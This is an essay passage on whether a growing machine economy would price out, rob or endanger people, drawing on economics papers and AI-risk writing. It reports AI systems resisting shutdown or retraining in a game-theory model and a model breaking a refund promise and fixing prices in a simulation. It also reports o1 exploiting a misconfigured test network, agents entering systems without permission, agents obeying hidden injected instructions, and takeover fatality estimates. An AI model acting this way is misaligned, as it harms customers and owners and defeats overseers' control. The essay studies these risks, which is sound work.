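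How long such a ceiling would last depends on how much room there is. Epoch AI treats land as limited across the whole solar system, since the material in it can also be turned into computers. If moving machines off Earth were cheap, the economy could still grow enormously before this limit forced up rents on Earth.

People's low physical needs also affect the total demand for land. In Song's example, the number of computers is fixed and people want only a set amount of output. As each computer improves, the rent on computers falls to almost nothing. Farmland would become cheap in the same way if only people wanted it, because they can eat only so much. But an economy that reinvests for the fastest growth has no such limit on the number of sites it can use.

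### What data centres have done so far

Data centres are the nearest thing today to machines that compete with people for resources. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that they used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's total, and projected about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. The share is higher in the United States, where Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* estimated it at 4.4 percent in 2023 and projected between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028.

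The clearest effect on prices is in the eastern United States, where PJM runs the electricity grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds auctions in which power plants compete for payments to be available in a future year. The price was $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year beginning in June 2024. It rose to $269.92 for the year beginning in June 2025 and to $329.17 for the year after that, the most that a temporary cap allowed. The auction for the year beginning in June 2025 cost $14.7 billion, and PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of that to existing and expected data centres.

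Households in the region had to help pay for this even if they used no more electricity than before, which is how people would be priced out according to the argument. The effect on their bills was much smaller than the jump in the auction price, because these payments make up only part of each bill. PJM expected the second increase to add between 1 and 5 percent to some customers' bills.

Growing demand can also make electricity cheaper. Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that American states where demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller increases in average retail prices. A grid costs about the same to maintain however much electricity it carries, so new customers can reduce what existing customers pay. The saving ends when the grid runs out of spare capacity and has to expand.

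Ireland has come closer to that point. Its Central Statistics Office reports that data centres used 22 percent of the country's metered electricity in 2024, up from 5 percent in 2015. In December 2025 the Irish energy regulator required new data centres seeking a grid connection to provide generation or storage to match their demand. A pure market would have given the scarce connections to the highest bidders, so the decision shows that governments can intervene while data centres are still a modest part of the economy.

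PJM and Ireland are short of power stations and transmission lines, which take years to build, but investment can provide more of both. The high prices are therefore good evidence that large new buyers can raise costs for everyone else in the short run, but weak evidence that energy will stay expensive for decades. Today's data centres also mostly serve human customers, whereas the long-run argument concerns machines that buy energy for their own purposes.

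Water and land show less competition, at least nationally. The Berkeley report estimated that American data centres consumed about 66 billion litres of water on site in 2023. American farms withdraw that much for irrigation in less than four hours, at the rate the U.S. Geological Survey recorded for 2015. The power stations that supply the data centres consumed about 12 times as much, still less than two days of irrigation. A national comparison can hide a serious shortage in a dry town, where a single data centre may be one of the largest users.

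The Department of Agriculture counted 880 million acres of American farmland in 2022. Ten thousand data-centre sites of 500 acres each, which would be a very large expansion, would cover less than 0.6 percent of that area. The machine economy would have to use nearly 90 times that much land to occupy half of the country's farmland.

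## Whether machines would respect human property

A family that owns its land can refuse a higher bidder, and a shareholder can live without wages. Both depend on someone enforcing their property rights, and once machines do most work, they may do most of the enforcing too.

### When taking pays

Suppose a machine company wants a site that people own. It can buy the site or take it. Taking pays when

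price avoided > cost of taking + future trade given up

A company that takes property must use force, may damage the site and may be punished. It also loses whatever it would have gained from dealing with the owners later.

Say the site would cost 100 units to buy, and seizing it would cost 60 in guards, repairs and fines. Seizing it would also end the company's trade with the owners, which earns the company 10 a year and is worth 100 today if it discounts future income at 10 percent a year. Seizing the site would save 100 and cost 160, so the company buys it.

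| Situation | Price avoided | Cost of taking | Future trade given up | Gain from taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People are strong and useful | 100 | 60 | 100 | −60 |
| Machines become stronger | 100 | 15 | 100 | −15 |
| Machines also need people less | 100 | 15 | 10 | 75 |
| Land also becomes five times dearer | 500 | 15 | 10 | 475 |

In this example, greater strength alone does not make robbery worthwhile. The company stops respecting the owners' title only when it can get most of what they sell elsewhere. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues similarly that societies have less incentive to care about people once AI replaces their labour. The last row shows that rising land prices make landowners rich but also increase the reward for robbing them.

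The calculation assumes that the company cares only about gain. A machine loyal to people would leave the site alone even if it would lose nothing by taking it. But a government or a billionaire with obedient machines could face the same calculation as the company.

### Laws that machines need too

The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 2009 that people should worry more about whether machines share their laws than about whether machines share their values. If machines settle their disputes with one another about contracts and property in the same courts and under the same rules as people do, a machine that robs people weakens the rules that protect it from other machines. Hanson compares people in such an economy to retirees. Workers could easily overpower retirees and take their savings, and would lose little useful labour by doing so, but they would upset a legal and financial system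 that they also rely on.

Matthew Barnett expects wages to fall below subsistence eventually. He thinks people would then live like retirees, trading with their property and government benefits instead of their labour. He also thinks the law will need fundamental reforms to include non-human minds, and that people who do not upgrade their own minds will hold a shrinking share of the world's wealth and influence.

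In episode 48 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI safety, Guive Assadi proposes giving AI systems property rights early, so that they come to depend on the same property system as everyone else. He argues that killing or robbing people would then endanger a property system that is very valuable to the AI systems. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work.

Under this argument, seizing the site also puts the company's dealings with other machines at risk. Suppose those dealings are worth 100,000 units, and seizing the site brings a 1 percent chance of a breakdown in which the company loses them all. The expected loss is 1,000 units, more than twice the 475 it would gain in the last row of the table. So the company leaves the owners alone, even though it is much stronger than they are and hardly needs them. This protection could also grow with the machine economy,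 whereas the value of trading with people may not.

The argument depends on that 1 percent. It holds only if other machines see the robbery of a person as a threat to themselves, and they may not. Retirees are an unusually favourable comparison, because most workers have parents and expect to retire one day, whereas no machine will become a person. If machines can tell human owners from machine owners, they can agree to protect only machine owners. Mowshowitz expects them to do so at some point if people hold on to too much wealth.

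### Owners whom the law left out

Law has often protected one group's property while helping that group take another's. In nineteenth-century America, settlers could buy, sell and mortgage land among themselves with fair confidence. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1823 that American Indians had only a right to occupy their land and could not sell it to private buyers. In 1887 Congress began to break up tribal land into individual plots and open much of the rest to settlers. By 1934 Indian landholdings had fallen from about 138 million acres to about 48 million, and this loss did not undermine the settlers' titles to their own farms.

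How settlers acquired land also fits the condition for when taking is worthwhile. In *Raid or Trade?* (1994), the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney argue that settlers tended to negotiate for land while tribes could inflict serious losses in a fight. Fighting became more common once the United States had a standing army, which made taking land by force cheaper for settlers and shifted much of the cost to taxpayers.

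Owners who lose power sometimes keep their property. Millidge notes that landowning aristocracies lost their dominance violently in many industrialising countries but peacefully in others. In Britain, many families kept their estates long after industrialists had overtaken them. But these families sat in Parliament and could marry their children to the children of industrialists, so industrialists had reasons to respect the landowners' property that might not apply to machines.

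These cases show that the powerful can keep property secure among themselves for generations while everyone else is dispossessed. Machines would therefore not necessarily have to respect human property to keep their own. The cases can't be used to estimate how often powerful newcomers dispossess weaker owners, because people remember the dramatic ones.

Machines might be able to take human property legally. They could lobby for a tax that few human landowners can pay, or persuade owners to sign contracts they do not understand. Millidge expects human political power to outlast human economic power, which would give voters some time to block such a tax.

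Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, doubts that property law would survive. In *AI and the Human Condition*, he finds it odd to imagine AI that can do everything but remains subject to human control and to property law as people understood it in 2025. He thinks it more realistic that AI would escape human control. If abundance does arrive peacefully, he expects people's ideas about property to change considerably.

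English property law survived the Industrial Revolution, so a technological change does not destroy property law just by being large. But Ben Thompson's second point is that if a few people owned nearly everything, the others would have good reason to vote for different rules, whether or not the machines respected property. Someone with no land or shares might be better off if the rules changed.

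### Legal rights for AI systems

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes making peace more profitable by giving AI systems with human-level abilities the legal rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. Corporations already have these rights, although they are not human and their goals sometimes differ from people's.

Under current law, an AI system belongs to the company that made it. Suppose one system shares 40 percent of its owner's goals and a replacement would share 80 percent. The owner will want to switch off or retrain the first one. A system that foresees this has a reason to resist, so people have a reason to act before it can.

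Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off cooperating, but each does better by betraying the other. Suppose each side gets 50 if both hold back and 20 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 80 and the other gets nothing. Attacking is then better for each side whether the other holds back (80 instead of 50) or attacks (20 instead of nothing). So both attack, and each gets 20.

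Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening to punish the machines would add little, because a system that already expects people to switch it off has little else to fear. A simple right not to be switched off would benefit machines only at people's expense, and people cannot credibly promise to honour it as machines become more capable. A contract not to attack wouldn't work either, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach.

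One proposal for keeping peace between people and AI systems relies on a large number of ordinary deals. People might give an AI system computing power to use for its own purposes in return for a cure for a cancer. Each contract is small enough for a court to enforce and leaves both sides better off. If all this trade adds 60 to each side's payoff from peace, holding back brings 110, while attacking a peaceful partner brings only 80.

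Trade gives each side a reason to keep the peace only if it trusts the other not to attack. A side that expects to be attacked still gets 20 by attacking and nothing by holding back, so war remains possible even when both sides would much prefer peace. The gains from trade also have to be large, worth more than 30 to the machines in this example, and they may not be once machines can make almost everything that people sell.

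Salib and Goldstein answer that people will keep a comparative advantage for longer than many expect. That may be true, but a comparative advantage can be worth very little. People could offer computing power or land instead of work, but a strong enough machine could take these without paying. Knowledge or skills that machines lack would be safer to rely on, for as long as people have any.

The corporate comparison also has limits, since people run corporations and governments can dissolve them. Salib and Goldstein see rights as a foundation for further laws, not as enough on their own, because a machine that owns something and can sue also has something a court can take away.

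If machines were given property, their holdings could grow faster than people's. But Millidge warns that independent AI systems would have a clear incentive to unite against people who confiscated everything they produced. So the rules that best preserve the human share might also give machines the strongest reason to overturn them. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* welcomes an outcome in which people and machines share power. Millidge would rather avoid the choice about machine property by preventing AI systems from becoming able to copy themselves, trade and support themselves independently.

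### A ruler with a stake in its subjects

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson argues that even machines that don't care about people and can't be punished would often stop short of taking everything. In his model, a machine needs zinc to make paperclips, and it can either trade with the people who own the zinc or steal it from them.

The machine trades rather than stealing as long as people can punish theft and would lose less by punishing it than by allowing it. Thompson then considers what would still protect human property if people could no longer punish theft.

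If several equally strong machines each dominate a different area, people can move. A machine that takes everything drives its zinc producers to a rival, so it does better to take a little each year. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

If one machine rules everywhere, people cannot leave. But if it takes everything, they have little reason to produce more, so the ruler has a stake in leaving them something. Let *S* be what the machine gets in the year it takes everything, *s* what it gets in each later year, and *T* what it would get each year from a moderate tax. Let *δ* be the value today of one unit next year. The machine prefers the tax when

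*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

Suppose a machine can take everything people own, which brings in 100 units this year and 10 in each later year, or tax them, which brings in 40 every year. It chooses the tax if it values a unit next year at two thirds or more of a unit today. Thompson expects the machine to value future income more highly than that, because software with backups has no natural lifespan.

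In Thompson's bleakest case, the machine has only one opportunity to take from people and no interest in what happens to them afterwards. People can respond by producing only as much zinc as they need for themselves. This leaves almost nothing to steal, so a machine that wants more has to pay in advance. Thompson adapts this argument from Peter Leeson's study of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. He concludes that people face the worst outcome only if they cannot punish the machine, cannot leave and cannot count on it to be patient.

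All of this assumes that the machine wants something people produce. In the zinc example, patience protects people because the yearly tax is larger than what the machine would get each year after robbing them. Land, however, could be worth more to the machine without the people on it. Suppose a machine can either tax the farmers on a plot 2 units a year, or evict them and earn 10 units a year from computers there. It would earn more every year after evicting them, so a more patient machine has an even stronger reason to do it.

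Thompson assumes that the tax is worth more, and defends this by comparative advantage, since a machine might have better uses for its computing power than mining zinc. That argument helps a miner whose work is worth more to the machine than the land she lives on, but not a farmer whose field would make a good site for computers.

The other protections have the same weakness. People can take their skills to a rival's territory but not their land. Refusing to work gives them no leverage over machines that do not need their work.

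Medieval England shows how a ruler's interest in protecting people can run out. English kings protected Jewish moneylenders partly because they could tax them heavily. By the late thirteenth century, taxes and restrictions had ruined many of the lenders, leaving much less to tax. Edward I expelled the Jews in 1290, and the Crown took their houses and the debts people owed them.

People could also avoid catastrophe in Thompson's sense and still lack a sustainable place in the economy. He applies the same reasoning to slavery, where a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if doing so increased what it could extract from the people it owned. People would survive under such an owner, but they would have no claim to anything if it stopped needing them.

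### An economy ordered by power

Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, adapts what economists call a jungle economy, in which there is no law and anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. In this model, a machine that is stronger than every person and can always use more resources ends up with all the resources.

A new machine would not start out that strong, so Gans lets it spend resources on becoming stronger. He ranks people by strength from 0 to 1. If the machine reaches strength *y*, it can rob everyone below *y*, and its net gain is

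∫₀^*y* *f*(*s*) d*s* − *c*(*y*)

The first term is the total that all those people own, where *f*(*s*) is the holdings of people at strength *s*. The second term, *c*(*y*), is the cost of becoming that strong.

Suppose people own 100 units in total, spread evenly across the ranking. If strength *y* costs 40*y*², overpowering everyone (*y* = 1) costs 40 and brings in 100. Each increase in strength brings in more than it costs, so the machine takes everything. If strength costs 100*y*² instead, the machine stops halfway, after spending 25 to take 50. Going further would cost more than it brought in, so the stronger half of people keep their property.

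In Gans's model, the machine takes property from the weakest people first and uses it to rob stronger people. The result is less bleak if people can defend one another. The model does not let anyone form coalitions such as police forces and armies, which can protect people who could never protect themselves. It also has a fixed stock of resources, so the machine loses no future output when it robs the people who produce things.

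Gans then reaches a hopeful conclusion about an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips. He assumes that it can improve itself only by building other, more specialised systems, so to gain power it would have to build one whose goal is accumulating power. The new system would be stronger than its maker and have a different goal, so it would take the maker's resources as well. The paperclip system therefore has the same problem controlling its creation that people have controlling AI, and if it is intelligent enough to recognise this, it never builds the power-seeking system. It may still build research systems, since they cannot seize anything from it.

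The paperclip system therefore stays weak and has to get its resources through voluntary trade. Gans concludes that its existence cannot make people worse off. But voluntary trade can harm people outside the deal, such as tenants whose landlord rents their field to a machine company.

Gans says the hopeful result also fails if an AI system can make itself more powerful without changing its goals, and he leaves it to AI researchers to find out whether this is possible. A system might be able to do this if it can edit its own software, or train a successor and check that successor's goals.

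Even if the argument holds, people could still build machines designed to gain power. One reader of Millidge's essay on LessWrong expected the military and police to be the main groups forced to build dangerous AI, because they face opponents who fight back. The military and police exist to defend the existing order, including property. But machines strong enough to defend everyone's property rights would also be strong enough to cancel them, so people would have to trust whoever gave the machines orders.

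### What AI agents do with money today

Experiments with AI agents that trade are recent and mostly small. In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. It lost money, partly because it sold some goods below cost and let staff talk it into discounts, and mistakes like these mainly harm the agent's owner.

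Newer models are better at business and sometimes less honest. In early 2026 Andon Labs, which had helped to run the shop, tested Claude Opus 4.6 in a simulated vending-machine business and told it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The model promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. It also arranged with competing agents to fix prices.

The model faced almost no penalty for cheating, since the simulation had no courts. Its instructions also came close to encouraging cheating, and it may have realised that the customers were not real. The test is therefore fair evidence that an agent told to make money may cheat when it expects no penalty, but it shows little about what the agent would do in a market with working courts.

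AI agents can also lose their owners' money. In 2025, Microsoft researchers built a simulated marketplace in which some agents bought goods for customers and others sold them for businesses. When dishonest businesses hid instructions in their messages, some of the weaker models sent all their payments to those businesses. People who entrust their property to such agents could lose it without anyone using force.

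In 2026, AI laboratories' agents entered other organisations' computer systems without permission, outside any simulation. Capable agents evidently sometimes cross other people's boundaries when doing so seems to help with a task. But these agents were not trying to build up their own wealth, and they had no long-term trade with their victims to lose.

None of this tests whether shared law would restrain machines, because the agents owned nothing they could lose if property rights collapsed. A better experiment would let agents keep what they earn over many rounds and trade with people and one another. Researchers could then see whether the agents robbed people less often when robbing them made the agents' own holdings less secure.

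## Whether machines would leave the Earth's sunlight, matter and air alone

Machines might not take the resources people live on, even if no law stopped them, because space has far more. In a speech reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that most resources lie outside the biosphere and that the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. In another talk, organism.earth's *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, he predicts that AI systems will go to space for the matter and energy to build more robots. People and machines compete for land today, but in *The Limits to AIs* Bardi expects this to end once machines find better energy in space. Bardi thinks they may then leave most of the Earth to people.

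Eight billion human bodies, at about 100 watts each, use about 800 gigawatts, or about two parts in a million billion of the Sun's output. Farms, forests and seas need far more energy, but all the sunlight that reaches the Earth is only about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of that output.

By sparing the Earth, machines would give up a larger share of the available matter than of the sunlight. The Sun has about 330,000 times the Earth's mass, so machines that could mine the Sun would lose little by leaving the Earth alone. But the Earth makes up about half the mass of the four rocky planets, so machines that needed rock and metal would give up a lot. People live on a thin outer layer of the planet, but machines could hardly mine most of what lies beneath and leave that layer intact.

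### A gift of $77 from a fortune of $170 billion

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied to the hopeful argument in 2024 in Twitter posts that MIRI republished as *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*. He supposes that machines surround the Sun with a shell of solar collectors, known as a Dyson shell. To leave a hole for the Earth's light, they would have to give up 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's energy. The same fraction of the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that doesn't mean he will, and Yudkowsky argues that the same is true of machines and the Earth's sunlight.

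Random generosity would not help much either. Arnault could make about 2.2 billion gifts of $77 before he ran out of money, but he could spend $77 on many more things than that. People could offer to buy the light, but they would need to sell the machines something they could not get more cheaply elsewhere. Yudkowsky compares this to getting $77 from Arnault for a cookie. Comparative advantage doesn't solve the problem, because it does not guarantee that people could use that sunlight to make more of what the machines value than the machines could make with it themselves.

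Yudkowsky concludes that an agent with no reason to give up resources will refuse to give up even a small amount. If machines did have the goal of keeping people alive, the size of the Solar System would hardly matter, because 800 gigawatts is a small part of the sunlight that falls on the Earth alone.

This is a good answer to anyone who relies only on the vastness of space. But people already receive sunlight, so leaving it to them is more like Arnault not stealing from strangers than like him giving them $77. Law and habit keep him from stealing, and they might restrain machines that shared a legal system with people. Sunlight would be a hard case even then, because nobody owns the light between the Sun and the Earth, and a collector near Mercury could block it without trespassing on anyone's land.

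### Would any machine want all the light?

A machine with a modest goal would not need all of the Sun's energy. In the MIRI post, Yudkowsky treats the claim that at least one AI system would want everything as a separate premise, and he gives several reasons to expect it. One is that if a system escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company that built it would call it a failure and build another.

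Companies also train AI on ever harder problems, which he thinks rewards persistence. In a security test, OpenAI's 2024 model o1 was supposed to break into a program, but the program had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured part of the test system and used it to start the program and read out the answer. This is good evidence that training can make a system persistent within a task, but weaker evidence that it can make a system seek more resources, since o1 needed nothing more once it had the answer.

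Yudkowsky also argues that if training leaves an AI with a hundred separate desires, at least one of them probably has no upper limit, so the AI can always do slightly better with more energy. He adds that even a lazy AI might decide that the easiest course is to build a hard-working one.

The number of systems matters too. Suppose there are 100 powerful AI systems and each has a 99 percent chance of being content with little. If those chances are independent, the chance that all 100 are content is only about 37 percent (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). But systems trained in similar ways may well turn out alike, which would make it more likely that all or none are content. If only one system were greedy, some of the other 99 might also try to stop it from growing.

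*On Eating the Sun* argues that machines will probably turn at least half of the Sun into computers, fuel and other equipment within 10,000 years. If AI systems compete, those with more machines have an advantage, so each has a strong incentive to use the Sun before its rivals do. If they coordinate, they may be more careful about steps that are hard to reverse, but the post argues that they would probably still use up the Sun because they could later convert the machines into other machines. The argument is more convincing for competing systems. A coordinated group that wanted to keep its options open could wait, since it is much easier to take a star apart later than to rebuild one.

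Some AI systems may have goals that take few resources to satisfy. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* suggests that companies could give such systems what they want, such as positive feedback in training or a promise not to retire them. But the post warns that this stops being safe once the systems are vastly more powerful than people. For example, a machine whose only goal is to keep one server running forever would not need a second server, but it could always use more energy to protect the first from breakdowns, rivals and people who might switch it off. The machine might use a lot of sunlight to raise its chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 percent if doing so had no downside for it.

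A growth-maximising machine economy would by definition use all the sunlight it could, because any it left alone could have powered more machines. It is unclear whether competition would produce such an economy, and whether anything would stop it from spreading.

### Machines that care a little

If sparing people takes almost no resources, machines that cared about them only slightly might spare them. Yudkowsky's posts revived an earlier argument about this between Christiano and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. Christiano pointed out that people care a little about creatures much weaker than themselves. They kill cows when they benefit from it, but he doubts they would for an arbitrarily small benefit. He thinks humanity would collectively give more than a millionth of its resources to help weaker creatures get what they want. Humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed,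 and companies train AI systems to imitate them and to behave kindly. He therefore finds it hard to believe that AI systems would almost certainly care less than a trillionth as much about people as about everything else.

Soares answered that few of the many ways of caring about a weak creature leave it alive and well on its own terms. An AI might grant people wishes that ruin them, or reshape them into something it likes better. If it set aside a trillionth of its resources for creatures like us, it might use them to make an improved replacement. Christiano replied that someone who tries to help and sees that the recipients hate it will normally try something else. The exchange made Soares think it slightly more likely that an AI would keep people alive but warp them, instead of killing them, but the two still disagreed.

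Their disagreement depends partly on how a machine weighs people against its other aims. Suppose it would give up a millionth of everything it values to keep existing people alive. If doing so requires only a billionth, it spares them. Now suppose instead that each unit of sunlight is worth 1 to the machine when it runs computers and 0.001 when it keeps people alive. People then get none, because every unit is worth a thousand times more to the machine in a computer. A machine that cares only slightly about people will therefore spare them only if it values their survival for its own sake and does not compare every unit of sunlight with its best alternative use.

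Ryan Greenblatt estimates the odds of these possibilities in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he calls low-effort and very speculative. He assumes that AI systems have already seized effectively all power. He guesses that they would have about an 85 percent chance of having at least a small motive to keep people alive, and that there is a 20 percent chance a small motive would not be enough, which gives people about a 70 percent chance of being protected. After some adjustments, he puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people at about 25 percent, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone. Including deaths from the takeover itself and from machines that actively want to kill people, he expects about half of all people to die.

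A reader who accepted the structure of Greenblatt's argument gave no more than a 10 to 15 percent chance that AI systems would care about people even a little. The reader argued that if training had instilled real concern, the systems would probably not have taken over. The estimates differ so much because nobody has observed an AI system in this position.

*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone than to keep people alive, most probably by consuming the Earth for resources. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* instead expects AI systems to keep people in comfort on a tiny fraction of the available resources. It compares these systems to humans who discovered a civilisation of intelligent octopuses and would not want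 to let it die out if they could save it safely and with few resources.

Commenters on that post disagreed about what humanity's treatment of other species suggests. One cited indigenous peoples and extinct animals, and another cited efforts to save endangered species. Both are right. The UN Environment Programme counted 17.6 percent of the world's land and inland waters as protected in 2024, far more than a billionth. But species are dying out, often because farms and towns spread into their habitat and not because anyone wants them gone. A machine economy might likewise set aside a generous reserve for people and still harm those inside it.

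Machines could also keep people alive without leaving the Earth as it is. Greenblatt thinks a slightly caring AI might boil the oceans while people live in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. He estimates that this could take about a trillionth of its resources. He thinks preserving the Earth would take more, though probably still less than a billionth. People in a shelter would depend entirely on the machines' continued goodwill.

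### Promises, payments and the fear of being judged

Machines that cared nothing for people might still spare them if they got something in return. While still weak, they could promise to leave the Earth its sunlight, but once they were strong, that promise would be no safer than people's property. They would keep it only if breaking it would lose them the trust of other machines. A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggested that an AI might keep people alive to show aliens, or later versions of itself, that it can be trusted.

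Redwood Research lists payment by others as a reason for machines to spare people. An AI that spread through space might meet aliens who cared about humanity and offered something for its survival. Or the AI might suspect that its whole world is a simulation, run to see how it treats people. Suppose sparing the Earth costs it one planet if its world is real and earns it ten planets if the world is a test. If *p* is the chance that it is a test, sparing the Earth pays on average when

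10*p* > 1 − *p*

That means any chance above one in eleven. If the reward were a billion planets, a chance of about one in a billion would be enough.

But an AI would have little idea who was running the test, or whether they might reward it for sparing people or for growing as fast as possible. With stakes this large, even a tiny chance of a reward for growth could cancel the reason to spare the Earth. Soares also doubts that people who succeeded in controlling their own AI would want to spend planets on rewarding other AI systems in simulations. Greenblatt thinks that even a few powerful beings who cared could be enough, provided the AI took such offers seriously. Such offers are poor grounds for confidence because they depend on the existence and wishes of beings nobody has met.

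### Why being in a hurry matters

The first machines will be on Earth, which already has the mines, factories, power stations and spare parts needed to build more of them. Lifting a kilogram free of the Earth's gravity takes at least 63 million joules, about seven times as much as lifting it free of Mercury's. An economy trying to grow quickly would therefore use the Earth's matter and energy first, even if it eventually got nearly everything from space.

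Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the machines' expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. A commenter on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* also guessed that keeping the Earth livable would cause a delay closer to a month than a year. A machine that valued later gains as much as earlier ones would lose almost nothing by waiting that long. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated that each year of delay puts about one five-billionth of the reachable universe permanently out of range, because the universe is expanding.

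But an impatient machine would lose much more from the same month's delay. An economy that grows by 30 percent a year and loses a month is about 2.2 percent smaller at every later date, until it runs into some limit. That is more than 20 million times as large as a loss of one billionth. A machine that cared about people enough to accept a loss of one millionth would accept the loss of one billionth but not the loss of 2.2 percent.

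Rules that slow growth permanently would set machines back even more. If one group of machines keeps its factories clean and cool and grows by 29 percent a year, it will be about a third smaller after 50 years than a rival that grows by 30 percent. Greenblatt names this kind of race as a case in which machines that care slightly about people could still fail to protect them. All the machines might prefer to spare the Earth, but each would fall behind if it did so alone, like the company boards in the production web.

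The early stage is also when people have the most influence over machines. If people could hold the machine economy to strict limits on Earth until most of its growth had moved into space, the machines would then gain little by coming back, because space is so vast.

### How solar collectors would darken the Earth

To capture most of the Sun's light, machines would probably build a swarm of separate collectors instead of a solid shell. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out how to build such a swarm from Mercury's material. In their design, machines mine the planet and launch thin mirrors into orbit around the Sun, and energy from the first mirrors powers the next round of mining. The mining uses up the whole planet in 31 years, and the finished mirrors have enough area to cover a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance.

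Because the swarm grows exponentially, the machines move most of the material in the last four years. People on Earth would notice almost no change in sunlight for more than 25 years, then lose nearly all of it within a few years, so objections raised only after the sky darkened would come very late.

How much sunlight the machines would have to give up to avoid this depends on the design. Yudkowsky's 4.5 parts in 10 billion is the fraction of sunlight that hits the Earth. But the Sun is a disc in the sky, and a collector blocks some of the Earth's light whenever it crosses any part of that disc. At Mercury's distance, a hole big enough to leave the whole Sun visible from the Earth would cover about 14 millionths of the sphere. That is about 30,000 times Yudkowsky's figure, because most of the light that passes through the hole misses the Earth. The same share of Arnault's fortune would be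 about $2.3 million. A second layer of collectors farther out could capture most of the light that misses the Earth.

To avoid shading the Earth, each orbiting collector would have to turn edge-on or steer aside whenever it came between the Earth and the Sun. The machines could not leave a permanent gap among the collectors instead, because the Earth moves around the Sun and every collector's orbit crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit. Each collector would lose only about seven minutes of sunlight a year on average, but it would need sensors and some means of steering. Sparing the Earth would also require the machines to keep removing broken collectors.

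The machines would also have to direct their waste heat away from the Earth. Nearly all the energy that collectors absorb eventually leaves them as infrared radiation. If the swarm gave off this heat evenly in every direction, an Earth that also kept its normal sunlight could receive nearly twice as much energy as it does now, which would make it more than 50 °C hotter. Without sunlight, the infrared might keep the Earth from freezing, but crops would still fail because plants cannot use infrared to grow. Preventing this need not take much effort for a civilisation that could take a planet apart, but it would have to choose to do so.

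### Heat that nobody intends

Machines could make the Earth unlivable even if they had no use for anything people have. Redwood Research expects that if AI systems had all the power and no motive to keep people alive, people would probably die as a by-product of industrial expansion, perhaps because it boiled the oceans. This kind of harm could also happen in an economy where everyone kept legal title to their property.

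Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. The world now uses about 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use grew by 30 percent a year, it would reach 1,200 terawatts, or about 1 percent of absorbed sunlight, in about 16 years (ln(60) ÷ ln(1.3) ≈ 15.6).

To get rid of the extra heat, the Earth has to become warmer. A warm body radiates energy in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, measured from absolute zero. The Earth's average surface temperature is about 288 degrees on that scale, so if machines add heat equal to a fraction *x* of absorbed sunlight, the direct warming is about

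288 × ((1 + *x*)^¼ − 1)

| Years of 30% growth | Energy use | Share of absorbed sunlight | Direct warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 terawatts | 0.016% | 0.01 °C |
| 16 | 1,200 terawatts | 1% | 0.7 °C |
| 24 | 12,000 terawatts | 10% | 7 °C |
| 33 | 120,000 terawatts | 98% | 54 °C |

The direct figures leave out two effects. The oceans take decades to warm, so much of the 0.7 °C would arrive after the sixteenth year. Warmer air also holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. If the climate responded to this heat as scientists expect it to respond to carbon dioxide, the 0.7 °C would eventually become about 1.8 °C. The climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 that after about 7 °C of warming, some regions would at times be too hot and humid for people to survive outdoors.

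The dates depend heavily on the starting point and the growth rate. At 3 percent a year, energy use would take about 139 years to reach 1,200 terawatts, or 1 percent of absorbed sunlight. If only data centres grew, by 30 percent a year from the 415 terawatt-hours they used in 2024, and other energy use stayed level, reaching that threshold would take about 39 years. More efficient machines would delay the heat but not prevent it if energy use kept growing. An economy that grew by 30 percent a year but needed 5 percent less energy per unit of output each year would reach the threshold in about 19 years instead of 16.

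The source of the energy matters as well:

- **Coal, oil and gas** add heat when they burn, and their carbon dioxide goes on to trap far more. They could not power this growth for long, since at 30 percent a year today's proven reserves would run out in about 11 years.
- **Nuclear fission and fusion** add heat that would otherwise have stayed locked up in atoms. A typical nuclear power station gives off about two units of waste heat for each unit of electricity, and the electricity becomes heat when somebody uses it.
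- **Solar power beamed down from space** adds nearly all of its energy to the Earth as new heat.
- **Wind and water power** add almost none, because their energy would have turned into heat anyway.
- **Solar panels on the ground** add heat only where they are darker than what they cover. Suppose sand absorbs 65 percent of sunlight and panels absorb 90 percent, of which they turn 20 percentage points into electricity. Once someone has used the electricity, the panels have added 25 units of heat for every 20 units of electricity. Over dark forest or sea they would add very little.

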